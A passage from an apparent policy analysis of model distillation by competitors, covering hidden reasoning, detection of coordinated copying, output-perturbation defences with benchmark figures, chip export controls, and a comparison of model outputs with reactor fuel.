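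Hiding the model's reasoning, or showing only a summary, removes some of the most useful training material. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) states that hiding the reasoning makes standard distillation infeasible, and offers a method that learns from the original model's actions instead. Its tests simulate customer service tasks, such as looking up orders and booking flights. An owner cannot hide these actions from a customer who is paying for them. Summaries also leak a good deal, since the GSM8K scores of 52% to 55% came from them. Hiding the reasoning also keeps honest users from checking how the model reached its answer.

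Detection relies mainly on patterns across many requests. A single request from a copier may look harmless, but tens of thousands of near-identical requests aimed at one skill from coordinated accounts look suspicious. An honest company testing a product with thousands of similar questions could look much the same. Detection can also come late, as Alibaba's 151 million exchanges suggest.

The best measurements concern altered outputs. Allouah and colleagues propose a defence that mixes the original's word choices with those of a much smaller model:

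$$p_{\text{released}}(y) \propto p_{\text{original}}(y)^{1-\lambda}\; p_{\text{small}}(y)^{\lambda}$$

With λ at zero, users get the original model unchanged. As λ rises, the mixture suppresses the words that the original rates much more likely than the small model does, since a copier would presumably learn most from those. Suppose only two words are possible, and the original gives the better one a probability of 80% while the small model gives it 20%. With λ at 0.65, the value used on GSM8K, the released model picks the better word only about 40% of the time. The two models agree on most words, so the overall damage is much smaller.

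Allouah and colleagues compared this mixture with antidistillation sampling, an earlier method that steers the original away from answers that would improve a student. They tried two kinds of student. One treated all the answers alike, and the other gave more weight to the answers that helped it most:

| Test and defence | Original's score | Student that treats answers alike | Student that favours useful answers | Time to generate answers |
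|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1 |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9 times |
| GSM8K, mixture | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6 times |
| MATH, none | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1 |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9 times |
| MATH, mixture | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3 times |

Against the more selective student, the defences lowered the original's accuracy on GSM8K by 5 to 6 points and the copy's by 5 to 7. Honest users therefore lost almost as much accuracy as the copier did, and they also waited longer for answers. Both models lost less accuracy on MATH. A real copier could do more than reweight the answers, so these figures overstate how well the defences work.

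The American agencies recommend altering answers only for users suspected of copying the model, which would spare most users. But an honest customer who was wrongly suspected would get worse answers without being told. That is a serious problem for a state that relies on a foreign model. A power company can measure the enrichment of the uranium it receives, but a ministry would struggle to prove that its answers had become slightly worse.

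*The Open-Weight Paradox* also lists watermarks and fingerprints, hidden patterns that can later reveal where a model's training material came from. They help identify whoever did the copying but do not prevent it.

### What the copier still needs

A company that distills a model needs chips to train the student model and to run it for customers. Anthropic therefore argues that export controls on chips limit distillation as well as ordinary training. It has long supported such controls, but the argument is sound. In July, a White House official accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips for K3, according to Stan (2026), in *White House*. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. If the official was right, even a company with plenty of Claude's answers still needed restricted chips.

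The student model must also be capable enough to learn from good answers. In the reading study, increasing the student from 150 million to 8 billion parameters helped far more than collecting more answers, and tripling the number of documents hardly improved a simpler model. In the mathematics tests, the small student learned much less of the harder material.

Copies also usually trail their originals. SCSP gives Fable 5 a score of 163 and Kimi K3 a score of 158 on the same index. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A copier that depends on fresh answers has to keep collecting them as long as the original improves.

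A model's answers also do not reveal how its owner trained it. That knowledge stays with the owner's staff and in their records, and a company that has only copied the answers may be unable to make further progress once it can no longer get them. This risk is much greater for a state with no AI laboratory than for DeepSeek and Moonshot, which employ strong researchers of their own. *The Open-Weight Paradox* observes that cheap access to a foreign model does not give a country the capacity to train one.

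### Fuel and outputs side by side

| Question | Reactor fuel | Model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Does use consume it? | Yes, and the reactor needs new fuel regularly | No, a user can store an answer and use it again |
| Can the supplier count it? | Yes, by weight and enrichment, before and after delivery | The owner can count exchanges, but not what happens to the answers later |
| Can the recipient copy it? | No | Yes, at almost no cost, and it can sell the copies |
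| Does it shorten the path to the capability? | Yes for a state with centrifuges, by a share of the work that engineers can calculate | Yes for a developer with chips and a capable model, by an amount that nobody can calculate in advance |
| Can the supplier recall it? | Sometimes on paper, if the recipient cooperates | No, though the owner can refuse further answers |

The row on the path to the capability leaves out the harm that a model's answers can do by themselves. A state without chips or a laboratory can still use a general model's answers to attack a network, as long as it has access to the model and the owner's filters don't block those answers.

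Counting outputs is also less useful than counting fuel. Inspectors can calculate how many bombs a stock of uranium could make, but there is no formula for how much ability a student model gains from a given number of exchanges. The 10,000 scored documents passed on 90% of one narrow skill, while millions of exchanges may add little to a student model that is too small to learn from them.

When a model owner closes a customer's account, the customer keeps every answer it has saved and any model it has trained on them. These do not run out, unlike the fuel left in a customer's reactor and warehouse when a supplier stops deliveries. If the customer has published the trained model's weights, as Alibaba and Moonshot have done with their own models, other users keep it too.
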